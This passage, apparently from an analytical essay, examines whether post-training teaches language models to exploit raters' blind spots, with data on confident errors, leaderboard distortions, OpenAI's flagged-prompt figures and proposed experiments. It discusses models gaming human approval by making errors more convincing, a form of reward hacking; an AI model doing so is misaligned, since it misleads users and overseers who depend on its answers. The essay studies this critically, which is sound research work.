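Confident errors increased at every stage. Preference training added the most, 1.6 percentage points, but supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't reward approval, added 0.9, and verifiable-reward training, which uses automatic checks, added 1.0. Confident correct answers rose too. This looks more like a general effect of post-training, which concentrates probability on the top answer, than an adaptation to raters' blind spots. Raters also never see the internal probabilities being measured, and a model that assigns 99% probability to a false name can still write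 "I think".

Part of the effect comes from how the question is formatted. Huang and colleagues tested three other post-trained models with and without the usual chat formatting around the question, and concluded that changes inside the model account for most of the increase over the base model. Removing the formatting eliminated 49% of the increase in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B, so their counts support that conclusion only for Mistral-7B, and only narrowly. Stated penalties also reduced guessing in leading models without retraining them, so a change in the prompt can look like a change in the model.

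I would trust only the direction of these results. The preprint gives three different counts of confident errors for the same base Llama model (23, 38 and 63), and its tables are inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

Errors can also outlast the stage of training that produced them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) finds that once reinforcement learning reinforces a hallucination, later versions of the model keep recalling it. The model also becomes less likely to choose "none of the above" in multiple-choice questions. Penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point, a common safeguard, reduced the effect by only 0.52 points on average. A false answer in a finished model may therefore have begun as a guess that happened to be rewarded much earlier in training, and the finished model may recall it like any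 other fact.

Anyone can download the Tülu 3 models, so researchers could test this more directly by using the method of Wen and colleagues to compare how often people accept the models' wrong answers before and after preference training. These models were trained on a language model's preferences, so a full test would also need a version trained on human preferences.

### Errors that cost a lot to check

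If models exploit raters, errors should persist in claims that are hard to check, but such claims are often also hard to get right. For example, if a drug dose appears only in one obscure paper, a hurried rater won't find the paper, and the model may have seen it once or never. The unsupported claims about real papers that HalluHard reports could come from either rater exploitation or gaps in the models' knowledge.

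PopQA partly controls for how long answers take to check, because its reference answers come from Wikidata, a public database. A rater using Wikidata could probably check an answer about an obscure subject almost as quickly as one about a famous subject. Yet Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common on less famous subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between ten and 10,000 views a month. Errors can therefore be concentrated on obscure subjects even when answers about them take about as long to check.

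They also ranked the first token of the correct answer among the tokens the model could have produced next. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the median rank was 42 on PopQA and 6 on TriviaQA, which has more questions about well-known facts. A lack of knowledge is a natural explanation for the PopQA result. On TriviaQA, the model often had the right answer among its leading candidates but still strongly preferred another, so a lack of knowledge is less likely to fully explain those errors.

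The easiest check is to ask the same question again. Huang and colleagues did this ten times for each confident error and report that 68.4% of those errors were stable, meaning the model repeated the same false answer. A user who takes repetition as confirmation would accept these errors. That makes them hard to detect, but the repetition isn't enough to tell whether training on approval made them hard to detect.

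To separate the effect of checking from that of difficulty, an experiment has to vary one and hold the other constant. Wen and colleagues came closest when they repeated their training with true correctness as the reward, but that changed how accurate the check was rather than how much effort it took. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment held knowledge constant, but the user could never check the claims. It would have been more informative if half the evaluators had also seen the product table.

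Researchers could choose two sets of factual questions that a model gets wrong equally often before preference training, one with answers that take seconds to check and one with answers that take an hour. Suppose the model errs on 40% of each set at first. If errors then fall to 25% on the easily checked set and stay at 40% on the other, raters have taught the model something only where they could see its mistakes. That isn't yet rater exploitation, because the errors on the harder-to-check set haven't become more frequent or more convincing. If those errors rise to 50%, or if people given the same time to check now accept more of them, exploitation becomes a much better explanation.

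### Popularity and accuracy

A model that exploits its raters should become more popular without a matching gain in accuracy. But people also have good reason to prefer clear, polite and well-organised replies, and a model that improves in these ways can become more popular without becoming more accurate. Gaps between popularity and accuracy are therefore easy to find, but it is hard to tell whether exploitation caused them.

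Tülu 3 has a large gap between popularity and recall. Its AlpacaEval win rates rose by 19 to 23 percentage points during preference training, while its PopQA accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. Lambert says this stage greatly increases a model's "chattiness", but the win rates are already corrected for length, so longer replies shouldn't account for much of the rise. In Olmo 3, popularity and recall rose together during preference training, and in three of the four models they fell together afterwards.

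A comparison across developers' models shows little sign of a relationship between how often a judge prefers a model's answers and how well the model recalls facts. *Olmo 3* reports AlpacaEval win rates and PopQA accuracy for nine open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 32B has the highest win rate, 81.9%, but answers only 28.0% of PopQA questions correctly. OLMo 2 32B has the highest PopQA accuracy, 37.2%, and a win rate of 38.0%. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from these results, is −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models.

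This doesn't mean the judge was fooled. AlpacaEval consists of general requests, and a model can write a better letter than another while knowing less about minor politicians. The judge is also a language model rather than a person.

Visitors to LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, write a prompt, compare two anonymous replies and vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, analysed over 240,000 votes and found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters. This supports the ranking, but agreement about which reply is better doesn't measure how many errors either group missed. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), which cites earlier studies, argues that preference-based rankings favour perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive a model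 is to typical users. Neither claim rests on a new comparison of Arena rank with factual accuracy.

Arena scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to any model's behaviour. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents distortions in the ranking, including that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best. If ten equally good variants each have a measured score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above their true level by luck alone. If the variants do differ, choosing by votes favours whatever voters like, including errors they don't notice, so the company selects for approval even though the model hasn't learned anything from the votes.

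Adjusting a ranking for style and length is of limited help in identifying rater exploitation. It can remove the advantage of long or heavily formatted replies, but not that of an invented statistic that takes no more space than a real one. If raters miss errors because of an assertive style, adjusting for assertiveness also removes part of the effect under investigation. A ranking gap that disappears after adjustment could still come from rater exploitation through style, and a gap that remains may reflect better help.

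Votes on questions with known answers would be more informative. Researchers could take pairs of replies in which one is right and the other wrong, measure how often people choose the wrong one, and compare this rate across model generations. The two replies would need to be similar in other respects, because voters might otherwise choose a wrong answer for its useful advice. A rising rate would be much better evidence than a high overall ranking that errors are becoming more convincing.

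### Prompts that users had flagged

In 2026 OpenAI reported several improvements on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Its *Introducing GPT-5.4* compares that model with GPT-5.2 on such conversations. Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* and a DEV Community post repeat OpenAI's figures for the Instant models, which OpenAI also tested on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance.

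| New model | Compared with | Fall in false claims, flagged conversations | Fall in false claims, high-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web | Its predecessor | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web | Its predecessor | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% | — |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% | 52.5% |

(The DEV Community post lists 26.8% separately for medicine, law and finance and takes the match as a sign of a "structural" improvement. It is much more likely that the author repeated one combined figure three times.)

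Users can flag only the errors they notice. OpenAI counts false claims in the new replies, so it can also find errors that no user flagged, but only on prompts where a user noticed a mistake in an earlier reply. Subjects that users can't judge will be rare among those prompts.

Suppose half of all questions are about cooking and half about old treaties, and an older model gets 10% of each wrong. Users flag 50% of the cooking errors and 2% of the treaty errors, so cooking makes up 96% of the flagged prompts. A newer model then gets 5% of cooking questions and 15% of treaty questions wrong, so its overall error rate is still 10%. If errors on the flagged prompts change in the same proportions, the test on those prompts will show about 46% fewer errors.

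The flags can also favour the newer model. If users flagged the older model's replies, the older model failed at least once on every prompt in the set, but the prompts weren't selected for the newer model's failures. Two equally good models that make different mistakes would then get different scores, and the newer one would appear better. Testing both models on a second set of prompts, where users flagged the newer model's replies, would help to expose this bias. If the newer model is better, it should do well on both sets, though its lead should shrink on the second.

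If the models had adapted to what users notice, errors should have fallen faster on flagged prompts than elsewhere. In OpenAI's figures, the models improved more on high-stakes prompts than on flagged ones in all three comparisons. This is only mild evidence against that form of exploitation, because the flagged conversations were especially challenging, and questions about medicine or law may have gained more from new knowledge or better search.

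The two figures for GPT-5.4 also suggest how difficult the flagged prompts are. Its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its replies were only 18% less likely to contain any error. If errors were scattered at random and both models made the same number of claims, nearly 80% of GPT-5.2's replies and about 65% of GPT-5.4's would contain an error. If errors were rare, GPT-5.4 could produce the same gap by making about 22% more claims per reply. These estimates are rough because errors tend to cluster, but they show that a percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

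Users' standards for flagging errors may also change from year to year. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies Chatbot Arena votes on fixed versions of models, cast before voters see the models' names, and concludes that people's standards have risen. If users have also become stricter about facts, a set built from recent flags will contain mistakes that earlier users let pass, so a fall in errors on that set can't be compared directly with a fall on an earlier one.

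A random sample of conversations would avoid most of these problems. Experts would find the errors first, and the developer would then count how many of them users had flagged. This would give an error rate and a rough detection rate for the same replies, although users who notice an error don't always report it.

### How far would detection have had to drop?

Even without a measured detection rate, a large enough fall in errors limits what rater exploitation could have done. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, wrong answers on the first version of AA-Omniscience fell from 39% of all questions to at most 17%. Taking 17% as the later rate, undetected errors increased only if the share of errors that raters miss grew by a factor of more than 39/17, or about 2.3. If *d* is the detection rate for Grok 4's errors, the rate for Grok 4.20's must have dropped below

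1 − (39/17)(1 − *d*)

Nobody has published *d* for these answers, so the table tries several values.

| Detection rate, Grok 4 | Undetected errors, of all questions | Undetected errors rise only if detection drops below |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.0% | 89% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 54% |
| 70% | 11.7% | 31% |
| 60% | 15.6% | 8% |
| 56% or lower | at least 17% | They can't rise |

At the top of the table, a small drop in detection is enough, but the totals are also small. If detection fell from 95% to 88%, raters would still miss errors on only about 2% of questions.

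Errors fell less from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, from 49% to 37% of all questions, so detection would not have had to drop as far for undetected errors to rise. If raters caught 70% of GPT-5's errors, a drop to just under 60% would be enough.

The bound is even weaker for OpenAI's flagged prompts. Users noticed all the errors that put those prompts in the set, so the detection rate for these errors starts at 100%. If a new model makes any errors on the same prompts, users could miss some of them, and undetected errors would then rise from zero.

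The same calculation would help interpret a drop in detection if someone measured one. Suppose raters caught 80% of Grok 4's errors, or about 31 caught and 8 missed per hundred questions. Grok 4.20 abstains much more often. If its abstentions replaced 22 of the caught errors and none of the missed ones, 9 caught and 8 missed errors would remain. The detection rate would fall from 80% to 54% even though the model had learned no new way to fool raters. Only a rate below 54% would mean that raters now miss more errors than before, and finding out why would require comparing training methods.
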